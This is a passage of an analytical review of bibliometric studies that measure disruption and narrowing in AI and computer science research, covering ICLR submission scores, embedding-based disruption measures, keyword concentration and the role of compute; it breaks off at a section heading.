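*Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a small study by Lau and Lau, two students at the University of Hong Kong, covers the following years. It scored 16,202 papers from CVPR (the leading computer vision conference), NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, using OpenAlex and a version of the index that, like van Zutphen's, leaves out n_r and sets a threshold of five references. The average score fell in 2021 and rose through 2023 and 2024.

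A paper from 2024 had at most about two years of citations when the students scored it. Shorter citation windows tend to lower scores, so they would not readily explain a rise, but incomplete records might. With a threshold of five references, a paper with only four references listed in OpenAlex can never have a citing paper in n_b, so it scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The average would rise if OpenAlex had less complete reference lists for the newest papers.

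The sample is also uneven, with 59% of the papers coming from CVPR. The four conferences published 5,150 papers in 2020 and more than 11,150 in 2024, so the students probably scored fewer than half of the total. Lau and Lau also found a few rarely cited papers with very high scores, and suggest that these will influence the field before it widely recognises them. That is possible, but a paper with so few citations can easily reach an extreme score by chance.

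## Submissions to the ICLR conference, 2017 to 2025, scored four ways

Conference proceedings contain only accepted papers, so neither Liang and colleagues nor Lau and Lau could compare them with the papers that reviewers turned down. ICLR allows this comparison because it publishes the review scores and the decision for every submission. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, took all 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025, of which ICLR accepted 31%, and scored them for disruption in four ways. (Fan Huang is not the Huang of Huang and Xie.)

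Huang calculated the standard disruption index, had a language model rate each paper's title and abstract, and computed two scores from embeddings, which represent each paper's place in the citation network as a list of numbers. One score uses node2vec, a generic embedding method. The other, the embedding disruptiveness measure, comes from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026.

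### A past vector and a future vector

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to fix how the disruption index treats simultaneous discoveries. On 11 November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle in papers that cited each other. Every later paper that cited both then counted toward n_b for each of them. According to *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), this moved their disruption scores from the top 4% of papers to the bottom 1%. The index also counts only direct citations, so it misses influence that passes through intermediate papers. In sparse data, the index takes only a few distinct values, and small changes in who cites whom can change a paper's score a lot.

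The new measure starts with random walks. A program begins at one paper and follows citation links at random from paper to paper, recording the sequence it visits. Huang ran 80 walks of 160 steps from each paper. A walk can reach papers several citations away, so the measure also counts indirect influence.

The next step adapts word2vec, a 2013 technique that learns a vector for each word by training it to predict nearby words. Here the walks serve as sentences and the papers as words, but each paper gets two vectors, one past and one future. Training adjusts a paper's future vector to predict the past vectors of papers that build on it, and its past vector to predict the future vectors of papers it builds on. Both use only papers within five steps on a walk. The future vector ends up pointing roughly in the average direction of the past vectors of the paper's descendants, so it summarises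 what those descendants drew on.

The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the paper's two vectors. It ranges from 0 (consolidating), when the vectors point the same way, through 1, when they are perpendicular, to 2 (disruptive), when they are opposite.

Suppose vectors have two numbers instead of 100, and a paper's past vector is (1, 0). If its two descendants have past vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.9, 0.3) and the paper scores 0.05, because they draw on much the same work as it did. If the descendants' past vectors are instead (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.3, 0.9) and the paper scores 0.68.

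Two papers that inspire the same later work get similar future vectors whether or not they cite each other. In 1964, Peter Higgs and the team of François Englert and Robert Brout separately proposed the mechanism that gives particles mass. *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, a guide to Kim, Kojaku and Ahn's method, reports a disruption index of −0.27 for the Higgs paper and 0.15 for the Englert and Brout paper, but both score 0.96 on the new measure. Across 54.9 million papers, those that scored higher on the new measure had significantly higher odds of having won a Nobel Prize, while the disruption index showed no significant relationship.

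Some of the repaired cases look less like errors, though. Kim and colleagues list the 11 papers on which the two measures disagree most and describe them all as simultaneous discoveries. For example, they pair Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on electronic structure with a 1964 paper that Kohn also co-wrote, and Steven Weinberg's 1967 paper on leptons with one that Sheldon Glashow published six years earlier. If the later paper in a pair extends the earlier one, it should score as consolidating, and a measure that moves it into the top 6% loses that information.

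### The results

Huang matched 27,843 of the submissions, or 77%, to records in Semantic Scholar, a publication database, and kept only citations from one ICLR submission to another. The main test was whether each measure could pick out the 739 submissions with at least 33 such citations, the top 2%.

The results use the area under the curve (AUC), the statistic also used in the tests on prize-winning papers. An AUC of 0.83 means that a top-cited paper outscores a randomly chosen other paper 83% of the time. An AUC below 0.5 means that the measure tends to score top-cited papers lower than other papers.

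| Measure | Share of submissions it can score | AUC for top-cited papers | AUC for papers a second language model called disruptive | Correlation with citations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption index | 35% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Generic embedding (node2vec) | 18% | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.29 |
| Embedding disruptiveness measure | 62% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Language model's rating | 100% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

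The generic embedding ignores the direction of citations and gives each paper one vector. Huang scored a paper by the distance between the average vector of its references and the average vector of the papers citing it. Huang attributes the newer measure's better results to its use of citation direction, but the two measures also differ in how they calculate the score and which papers they cover.

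The disruption index does badly here partly because the network includes only citations between ICLR submissions. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which Huang attributes to the small number of these citations. Most of what an ICLR paper cites appeared elsewhere. For example, the Transformer paper appeared at NeurIPS, so a submission that cites it but nothing from ICLR has no references in this network. That submission scores 1 as soon as another submission cites it, like the zero-reference records in the dispute over the 2023 study. A fuller citation network would test the index more fairly.

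### How solid the 0.83 is

Zhou and colleagues warn that a test of an index is circular if the same information is used to calculate the index and to define the target group. Huang therefore leaves out the plain citation count, which would score a perfect 1. The embedding measure has a milder form of this problem because it uses the same citations and its training gives extra weight to well-cited papers. Huang also tells the language model that a widely cited paper may be consolidating rather than disruptive, so even a perfect measure of disruption need not pick out the top-cited papers.

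The comparison may also favour the embedding measure. Only 12,831 submissions have any citation from another submission, yet 22,302 have an embedding score, so at least 9,471 of the scored papers have no such citations. Almost all papers with a disruption index have at least one. If each AUC uses only the papers that a measure can score, the embedding measure was tested on separating top-cited papers from a largely uncited group, which is easier than separating them from other cited papers.

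It is also unclear what the scores of those 9,471 papers mean. In Huang's version of the training, a paper's future vector is trained on the papers that cite it, directly or indirectly, so the future vector of a paper without citations has almost no training data.

Huang's search for simultaneous discoveries suggests that the number of citations from other submissions matters. Huang looked for papers from the same year with nearly identical future vectors and found 483,809 pairs. One of the two closest pairs matched a paper on embedding networks with taxonomies to one on least-squares regression, an unrelated topic. Excluding pairs with a shared author left 482,850, and also requiring both papers to have at least three citations from other submissions left 334.

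The result also varies between runs. Huang's main run used 80 walks per paper. Five reruns with 20 walks and various settings gave AUCs between 0.72 and 0.76, but three more with 20 walks and different random seeds gave 0.59 to 0.61, no better than the disruption index. Huang attributes the drop to the smaller number of walks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other five reruns also used 20.

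Individual rankings are even less stable. Papers that ranked high in the main run tended to rank slightly low in the five reruns, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.10. Huang traces this to the order in which the program feeds walks into the training. Runs that differed only in their random seed agreed better, with a correlation of about 0.55, but when two such runs were compared, only 27% of the papers in either run's top tenth were in both. Huang concludes that the overall distribution of scores is reliable but individual ranks are not. However, the AUCs range from 0.59 to 0.83, so even the overall distribution seems less reliable than Huang concludes.

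### Ratings by a language model

Huang gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the title and abstract of every submission and asked it to score the paper's disruptiveness from 0 to 10. The prompt defined disruption as ideas, methods or findings that make other researchers abandon earlier directions, and distinguished it from quality, novelty and citation count. This approach needs no citations, so it can score a paper as soon as it is published.

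GPT-4o mini's ratings were slightly worse than chance at picking out top-cited papers, which isn't necessarily a failure given the definition in the prompt. Huang therefore had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 label a sample of 50 papers as disruptive or consolidating, and the ratings matched those labels with an AUC of 0.75.

This evidence is weak. Claude labelled the sample twice, calling seven papers disruptive the first time and four the second, and only two papers were on both lists. Huang counted all nine papers on either list as disruptive. With only nine, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. Claude's labels may not rest on the text alone, because it also received each paper's disruption index, citation count and acceptance status, with an instruction not to copy the index. No human expert labelled any of the papers.

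Four other models from four companies rated 2,000 of the papers with the same prompt. Correlations between the ratings of any two of the five models ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. The models evidently agree to some extent on which abstracts look disruptive, but they learned from much of the same text and could make the same mistakes. The scale is also coarse. Of 27 papers that won ICLR's outstanding paper award, GPT-4o mini gave most a 7 and only one an 8. About a sixth of all submissions got a 7 or more.

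The paper with the 8 introduced a general mathematical framework for diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. It ranks at only the 26th percentile on the embedding measure. Huang calls this a blind spot because the paper shaped its field. But it built on earlier diffusion methods that later authors kept using, so a low score for displacement may well be correct.

Shao, Xu and Li (2026), in *SciNet*, also rated disruption from titles and abstracts, using GPT-5, to compare search tools for scientific papers. Tools whose results had higher ratings generally also found papers with higher scores on the disruption index. This agreement is much weaker than agreement on single papers, because better tools may find more prominent work.

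Instead of asking a language model for ratings, Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured how surprising a paper is by how poorly a model predicts its text. The most surprising papers were unusually common among both the most celebrated and the most discounted. If surprise leads to either extreme, a text-based score could detect something real and still, like the GPT-4o mini ratings, show no average relationship with citations.

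### Review scores and later disruption

Huang finds that peer review does not predict disruption. Among accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and embedding score is −0.003. Accepted and rejected papers have almost the same average embedding score (0.760 and 0.762), and rejected papers are slightly more likely to be in the top tenth (10.3% against 9.5%).

Noise in the reviews would not hide a substantial relationship. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that two first-round reviews of the same ICLR 2025 paper correlate at only 0.22. By their model, the average of four reviews would still correlate at about 0.73 with the opinion that reviewers share, so this noise would shrink a true correlation by about a quarter.

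Noise in the embedding scores is the bigger worry. If runs with different seeds correlate at 0.55, both kinds of noise together would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 between reviewers' shared opinion and disruption to about 0.16, which is easy to detect in 8,586 papers. But the main run and the reruns ranked papers in nearly unrelated orders, so at least one of them reflects little that is stable about the papers. If the main run does, its correlation with review scores would be close to zero even if reviewers can foresee disruption.

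The correlation is even weaker among accepted papers alone, because their review scores vary less. Comparing accepted with rejected papers avoids this problem, but not the noise in the embedding scores.

Other studies also find that reviews predict little about a paper's later influence. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 between review scores and citation rate for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) linked 28,033 papers with public reviews to SciSciNet. Human review scores correlated at −0.09 with the disruption index, and scores from language models at −0.21, so well-reviewed papers may be slightly less disruptive. However, Akella and colleagues matched every paper by title, whereas Huang matched only 77% using a database that covers preprints well.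 Akella and colleagues checked only 50 of their links, so some of the others may be wrong.

Huang also writes that 71% of the 24,900 rejected submissions never reappear on arXiv or in any indexed venue, which leaves 7,167 that do. This is hard to reconcile with the 27,843 submissions that Huang found in Semantic Scholar. ICLR accepted only 11,213 papers in these years, so at least 16,630 of the submissions found there must have been rejected. The share of rejected submissions that never reappear is probably much lower than 71%.

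Some of the paper's other large numbers follow from its definitions. Huang calls a paper a "topic initiator" if its topic at least doubled its share of ICLR submissions over the following three years, compared with the two years before. The topics of these papers grew 7.55 times as much as those of comparison papers. A large gap was inevitable, because Huang selected the papers for that growth, and every paper on the same topic in the same year gets the same label. The figure doesn't show that the papers caused the growth.

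### A flat line over nine years

Huang describes the average embedding score as essentially flat from 2017 to 2025, in contrast to the decline that Park and colleagues reported for science as a whole. The yearly average was highest in 2017, at 0.823, and lowest in 2024, at 0.747. That gap is at least 0.6 standard deviations, about ten times the change that Petersen and colleagues dismissed as noise. With 489 submissions even in 2017, the gap is too large to be chance variation in who submitted.

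The high scores at the start may come from the data. Huang's network begins in 2017, so that year's papers have almost no earlier submissions to cite, and their past vectors get little training. An untrained vector stays near its random initial values, and two unrelated vectors of 100 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, which gives a score near 1. Early patents scored too high for a similar reason when researchers left out references from before 1976. Recent papers have the opposite gap in their data, because few later submissions have had time to cite them.

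Kim and colleagues excluded the first three and last three years of their data, along with papers that had fewer than five citations. The same year cutoffs would leave only 2020, 2021 and 2022 of the ICLR series. Kim and colleagues also consider change over time hard to measure with their method, because it would require retraining, which takes a lot of compute. In a single training run, a 2017 paper has eight years of later citations, while a 2024 paper has one. A fair comparison would need a separate run for each year's papers, with the same number of years of later citations in each.

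The mix of scored papers also changes from year to year. Huang found 99% of the 2017 submissions in Semantic Scholar but only 71% of those from 2025. The missing papers are mostly rejected ones that were never posted as preprints, so the averages for recent years leave out many of the weakest submissions. It is hard to tell which way this biases the trend, since accepted and rejected papers have similar scores.

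The average could also hide a real decline. If the 42% or more of scored papers without citations have nearly arbitrary scores, a fall among the remaining papers would appear in the average at less than 60% of its true size. Even a reliable flat trend would cover only a short period, starting after the rise in disruption that Tang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues reported for the years after 2010 or 2014. It could rule out a steep fall within ICLR since 2017, but not a return to the level of the 1990s or a slow decline over several decades.

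If the flat line is accurate, it would also mean that the number of highly disruptive papers has grown. ICLR submissions rose 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, so if the average and spread of scores stayed the same, the number of papers above any fixed score rose about as much. In science as a whole, Park and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed roughly constant for decades.

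## Computer science, 1990 to 2025: narrowing attention and the supply of new ideas

Lu and colleagues study computer science from 1990 to 2025, a period long enough to show a slow narrowing of the field that nine years of ICLR submissions would miss. They mostly count words rather than citations, using the titles and abstracts of their 7.2 million computer science papers, and they do not calculate a disruption index. They argue that breakthroughs depend on researchers paying attention to different things, and that each success in AI attracts so many people that it uses up the variety the next one would need.

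### Keywords since 2017

To measure attention, a program picks ten keywords from each abstract, favouring words that are frequent there and rare elsewhere. It then counts how many papers share each keyword in a given year. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, summarises how unequal these counts are. If x₁ to xₙ are the counts from smallest to largest, then

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × sum of all counts) − (n + 1) / n

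The result is 0 if every keyword has the same count and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all the uses. Four keywords with counts of 1, 1, 1 and 7 give 2 × 34 / 40 − 1.25 = 0.45.

The coefficient for computer science stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 by 2025. The rise also appears with five or fifteen keywords per abstract. From 2017 to 2025, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

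This coefficient can rise simply because there are more papers, even if researchers' interests stay the same. Suppose each paper has two keywords, one of 100 equally popular standard terms and a name that its authors coined and nobody else uses. In a year with 300 papers, each standard term appears three times and each coined name once, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. With 500 papers it is 0.33. The checks that Lu and colleagues describe do not hold the number of papers constant. Still, computer science had been growing for decades before 2017 while the coefficient stayed flat, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the break.

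An older study did control for volume. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI preprints posted up to August 2020 into several hundred topics and measured how evenly the papers were spread across them. Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from 2017, and the result was much the same when they sampled 1,000 papers from each year. They found a plateau with hints of a decline, which is milder than their title suggests, but the date matches. The Transformer appeared only in 2017, so it can hardly have caused a change that began that year. The wider boom in deep learning is a more likely cause, although Lu and colleagues smooth their curves over three years, which blurs the timing.

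*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of random pairs of papers drawn from 440,000 computer science preprints. The average distance in vocabulary, which does not depend on the number of papers, fell almost linearly from 2015 and slightly more slowly after 2021, so language models did not speed up the narrowing. Some of the fall may come from format. Removing 105 standard phrases, such as those about licences and authors' roles, eliminated most of a similar decline in biomedicine. The paper made no such correction for computer science, where the share of papers following a common five-section template rose from 25% to 55%.

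Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, about 19% of that year's total. But the conferences also grew, from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so the number of papers without that keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Some of these papers use language models without naming them in the title, so the number of papers that don't use language models grew by less.

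| | Papers | Controls for the number of papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI preprints to 2020 | Yes, in one check | Diversity rose after 2012 and stalled from 2017 |
| Lu and colleagues | All computer science, 1990 to 2025 | No | Attention concentrated after 2017 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science preprints, 2015 to 2025 | Yes | Steady fall in diversity from 2015 |
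| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five AI conferences, 2017 to 2025 | No, gives counts | Language models surged while other work also grew |

The narrowing is credible because different methods find it. Attention has become more concentrated in some topics, but researchers may still be working on as many topics as before.

### Researchers who change subfield

Lu and colleagues label each author every year as working in AI, systems or theory, based on which field most of their papers are in. They count a move whenever an author's label changes from one active year to the next. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81% ended in AI. They describe this as over half of the researchers who changed topic, but it is a share of moves, and one person can move several times.

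Half of all moves would end in AI even if people only went back and forth between AI and systems, so the net flow is more informative. AI gained more people than it lost in every year. The 46.19% of moves that ended elsewhere include every departure from AI, so AI's net gain was at least 7.6% of all moves, or about 70,000. The AI label is broad, though, and covers QR codes, educational robotics and currency recognition as well as neural networks.

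Systems and theory seem to be losing some of their most established researchers to AI. The probability of moving into AI peaks at an academic age of 31.8 years, counted from a researcher's first publication, which is later than Lu and colleagues' description of the movers as mid-career suggests. They also report that the probability peaks at the 82nd percentile of status when status is measured by publications. When it is measured by citations, their coefficients put the peak above the 100th percentile, so the probability rises all the way up the scale.

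Researchers are also converging within AI. Specialists in language processing used to publish mainly at their own conferences, but the share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025, according to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026).

### Counting nouns as ideas

A field can concentrate its attention and still produce plenty of new ideas. To count them, Lu and colleagues treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea, with these rules:

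- A noun is stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next.
- It counts as new in the first year it is stable.
- It counts as dead after three years in a row without being stable.
- A dead noun comes back to life if it becomes stable again.

For example, a noun that appears in at least ten papers every year from 2004 to 2007, and in almost none before or after, is new in 2004, last stable in 2006 and dead in 2009. The number of active ideas is the number of nouns that have ever been stable minus those currently dead.

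New nouns, as a share of all stable nouns, rose sharply around two breakthroughs and then fell back. One was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and the other was the Transformer. Nouns also fell out of use in waves, sometimes with a delay.

Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words long before 2017, so the most influential idea of the period probably added neither to the list of new nouns. Conversely, the name of a phone, dataset or disease counts as a new idea once enough papers mention it, as "covid" almost certainly did in 2020. Lu and colleagues found the same cycles when they repeated the analysis with noun phrases, which can distinguish "language model" from "model". This partly answers the objection, but a new phrase may still be a new name for an old method.

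The threshold of ten papers causes another problem because it stays the same as the field grows. To count as active, a noun has to appear in one paper out of 10,000 in a year with 100,000 papers, but only one out of 50,000 in a year with 500,000. The number of active ideas will therefore tend to rise with the number of papers, even if authors use the same vocabulary.

Some of the nouns do not come from research. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, checked 10,000 journal abstracts from all subjects in OpenAlex, the database that Lu and colleagues used. About 12% were faulty, with problems such as citation strings, cookie banners and text cut off mid-sentence. The share was 20.5% for papers from before 2000 and 6.5% for 2020 to 2025. Nouns from faulty records could therefore enter the count in early years and "die" as the records improved.

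Other abstracts are missing because OpenAlex removed those of closed-access articles from Springer Nature in 2022 and from Elsevier in 2024, according to *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024). OpenAlex kept the abstracts of Springer Nature articles that had a free copy in a repository. AI researchers post free preprints more routinely than most researchers. Because Lu and colleagues dropped every paper without an abstract, their data may overstate AI's share of computer science.

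### The carrying-capacity curves

In ecology, carrying capacity is the largest population that an environment can sustain. Lu and colleagues apply the concept to the number of active ideas in year t and fit an S-shaped curve:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, r is the growth rate, t₀ is the year when growth is fastest, and n₀ + K is the ceiling. From a later year t_d, they multiply the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), which makes it fall away from the ceiling. If r_d were 0.05, the number of ideas would be 14% below the S-curve after three years.

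They fit this model separately to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, and the fall that followed was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the number of active ideas has started to bend downwards before reaching a new ceiling. They conclude that each cycle exhausts its ideas faster than the last, but say the data since 2022 are too thin for a definitive claim.

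The fits are weak evidence for this pattern. The model has six adjustable parameters, and the AlexNet period has only about six yearly values, so the curve could fit almost any sequence. The period after 2017 has eight values at most. The model also assumes a decline, so fitting it cannot show whether one occurred. Because the most recent cycle is incomplete, the claim that the falls are getting steeper rests on only two falls, after AlexNet and after the Transformer.

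The latest fall may be an artifact of where the data end. A noun is stable in 2025 only if it also appears in at least ten papers in 2026, but the database copy dates from December 2025. No noun can therefore be stable, new or revived in 2025, while older nouns continue to die. If the curve runs to 2025, its last point cannot be higher than the one before, whatever researchers did that year. If it stops at 2024, the bias is smaller but in the same direction, because 2024 nouns need ten papers in the incomplete records for 2025. Many rare nouns are probably close to that threshold. If a fifth of the 2025 papers were missing, a noun with 12 papers in the full record would typically have nine or ten.

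Lu and colleagues also applied the method to structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. New ideas rose and fell around the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, a technique for imaging frozen molecules, and again around AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures. Industry drove only the second cycle, so the pattern does not depend on corporate research. The second peak was smaller than the first, whereas in computer science the second was larger. New ideas began rising again in 2024, even though missing data should have pushed the measure down. The bias from missing data at the end of the series may therefore be modest, at least for the share of new nouns.

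The AlexNet and Transformer papers' shares of citations each peaked and then declined, which is a separate sign of exhaustion, though most influential papers follow this pattern. The Transformer's curve is also doubtful because Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that its OpenAlex entry is fragmented.

### AI compared with the rest of computer science

Lu and colleagues find that AI gains more new ideas than the rest of computer science and loses fewer, although they write in their study's title that stronger AI breakthroughs "hasten their own exhaustion". AI and other subfields initially moved in parallel, and AI's lead widened with each breakthrough. Outside AI, the share of new ideas has dropped below its pre-2012 level.

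These results fit the title poorly. If AI were running out of ideas, the shortage should appear first in AI. A decline from a peak also doesn't show exhaustion if the level remains higher than it was before the peak. The data are more consistent with AI drawing people and attention away from systems and theory, where fewer new terms now become widely used. That conclusion is also uncertain, because new terms reach a fixed threshold more easily in a fast-growing subfield than in a slow-growing one.

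Their broader argument could still be right. Most of the field dismissed deep learning for decades, so the next breakthrough may also come from an unfashionable area. If such areas are losing researchers, a flourishing AI literature would not make up for the loss.

Lu and colleagues also suggest how peer review could reinforce concentration. Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation with 100 scientists, five submit about 20 papers per round and the others about two. When reviewing duties depend more strongly on submissions, accepted papers cluster more tightly around the tastes of the prolific five. The simulation assumes that a mismatch with a reviewer's taste counts against a paper 7.5 times as much as an equal departure from its author's expertise, which the model uses to measure quality. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible,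 and Lu and colleagues claim no more than that. It does not estimate how large the effect is at real conferences.

### Large fields and a fixed canon

The idea that growth can slow a field down predates the 2026 study. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including AI. Evans is also an author of the 2026 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

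"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) found that the ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year as a field grows. The correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those that published 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Disruption scores also fell with field size.

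Chu and Evans offer two explanations. The first is that readers with too many papers to consider judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors present their work in those terms. The second is that new ideas arriving too quickly keep one another from spreading. They compare a field to a sandpile, where a single grain can set off an avalanche if grains fall slowly, but avalanches disrupt each other if grains fall fast. Consistent with this, the few papers that reached the top 0.1% in the largest fields typically did so within a year, too quickly to have built up attention gradually, whereas papers in small fields typically took nine years.

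Large fields also tend to be older, and age could explain the pattern. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans adjusted for subject and year. After this adjustment, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply an increase of about 0.25, so the adjustment removes nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect of size.

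Citations can also become more unequal as a literature grows, even if authors don't change how they choose what to cite. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) simulated a community of readers and enlarged its literature from 200 papers to 800. Citation inequality rose by 21% to 31%, depending on the model, but turnover among the papers also rose, so inequality alone is poor evidence that a field has settled on a fixed canon.

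AI may be an exception to the pattern in large fields. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the study's conclusion "very plausible" but names deep learning as a case where new work still spreads quickly, because small laboratories can check the results themselves. Anyone with the code and a standard benchmark can see whether a new network beats the old one. This helps methods that outperform existing ones immediately, but does little for those that would need ten years of work to become competitive.

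### Whether concentration is efficient

When one approach clearly works better, it makes sense for most researchers to adopt it. They can share software and data, compare results and improve on each other's work. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn regarded such convergence as the normal state of science. Chu and Evans concede that they cannot directly rule out a similar explanation for their data, in which small fields explore until they find a productive canon and then grow because of it, but they doubt that one canon could support the best exploration for many decades.

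Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the diversity they measured may be "dysfunctional", with academics using older methods out of habit or because they lack the skills or computers for newer ones. If so, part of any narrowing would come from people giving up inferior work. Klinger and colleagues also found that companies cover a narrower range of topics than other institutions and specialise in methods that need a lot of data and compute. Papers involving companies received about twice as many citations on average, so other researchers evidently found this work useful, or at least hard to ignore.

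Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before deep learning took over. Those who kept to their old topics lost citation impact relative to others, while those who moved towards the new methods but kept some connection to their earlier expertise gained the most. Citations partly measure popularity, so some gain from moving to a popular topic is expected. But the advantage of a partial move suggests that researchers' self-interest preserves some variety.

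The timing of the breakthroughs also supports this view. Attention had been narrowing for about five years when large language models took off, and Lu and colleagues themselves describe each breakthrough as more capable than the last. Concentration had therefore not yet used up the material for new breakthroughs by 2022. They could reply that language models are built on the Transformer, and so extend the dominant approach instead of replacing it.

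They answer the efficiency argument by saying that a field can pursue its best approach and still keep working on alternatives, and that its institutions determine whether it does. Klinger and colleagues give an economic reason why individual choices may not be enough to sustain the alternatives. Someone who maintains an unfashionable method bears the burden, while any eventual benefit goes to everyone.

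The disagreement therefore depends on how many people an alternative needs to survive. A falling share is harmless if the field grows fast enough to keep the number of people steady, which may have happened in much of AI, judging by the conference counts. It matters if a topic drops below what Klinger and colleagues, borrowing from the economics of biodiversity, call its "minimum viable threshold". They proposed measuring that threshold for AI topics, but none of the studies here has done so. Without it, a rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.26 to 0.33 could be a warning or a sign of a healthy field.

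## Whether work that needs more compute is less disruptive

Rising compute could be one reason attention has narrowed, because large training runs reward people who improve the dominant approach and can pay for the compute. The two trends overlap in time, but that is weak evidence that one caused the other. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same years will correlate, and one value a year since 2010 gives only about 15 points to compare. A third factor could also have caused both, such as the money and people that came into AI once deep learning began to work.

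The dates also fit badly with the idea that compute lowers disruption. In science as a whole, the steepest reported fall in disruption came between 1945 and 1990, before anyone spent much on training models. In AI, training compute began to grow much faster around 2010, yet Liang and colleagues found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2010, and Tang and colleagues apparently found the same after 2014. If compute does lower disruption, something stronger must have raised it in those years, unless the measured rise is an artefact.

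### How compute could raise or lower disruption

Needing more compute may make work less disruptive by making radical ideas riskier to try. Suppose a radical idea has a 5% chance of working. A team with enough compute to test 100 such ideas at small scale should get about five successes. If an idea shows its value only at full scale, and one run uses up the budget, the team has a 95% chance of getting nothing. The team could sensibly choose a modest change to a method that already works instead, and later authors would probably cite the result along with the original method.

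How much this matters depends on how much compute it takes to test a new idea. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 methods by adding up the experiments in each method's original paper. The methods were used in pretraining, the first stage of training, for two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine methods took almost no compute, and about half of the 36 each needed no more than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Training all the models in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on one machine with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI. Training GPT-4 took about 500,000 times as much.

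Among methods that needed a measurable amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, so testing a typical new idea takes more compute than it used to, but a smaller share of what a frontier model uses. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later trials at larger scale. The sample also contains only ideas that succeeded, so it leaves out any that needed too much compute to try.

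Expensive hardware also limits who can take part. If a few companies own most of the chips, they decide which ideas get a large trial, and Klinger and colleagues found that companies cover a narrower range of topics. But company papers score higher on disruption than academic ones and lower on novelty, so having fewer participants could reduce the number of unusual ideas without reducing the number of disruptive ones.

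Compute can also raise disruption by making an old idea work. Attention was already in use before 2017, but as an addition to recurrent networks. Those networks process a text one word at a time, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. The Transformer kept attention, dropped the recurrence and processed all the words of a training text in parallel, which suited the chips that researchers already had.

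More compute also lets researchers test more of their ideas that need little compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Ryan Greenblatt's equation, in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this equation, doubling research compute with the same staff would speed up progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, and the faster progress could come entirely from work that consolidates earlier research rather than disrupting it.

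Falling disruption could instead be causing compute to rise. If good new ideas became scarcer, companies might rely on larger training runs to make progress.

### Compute and citations

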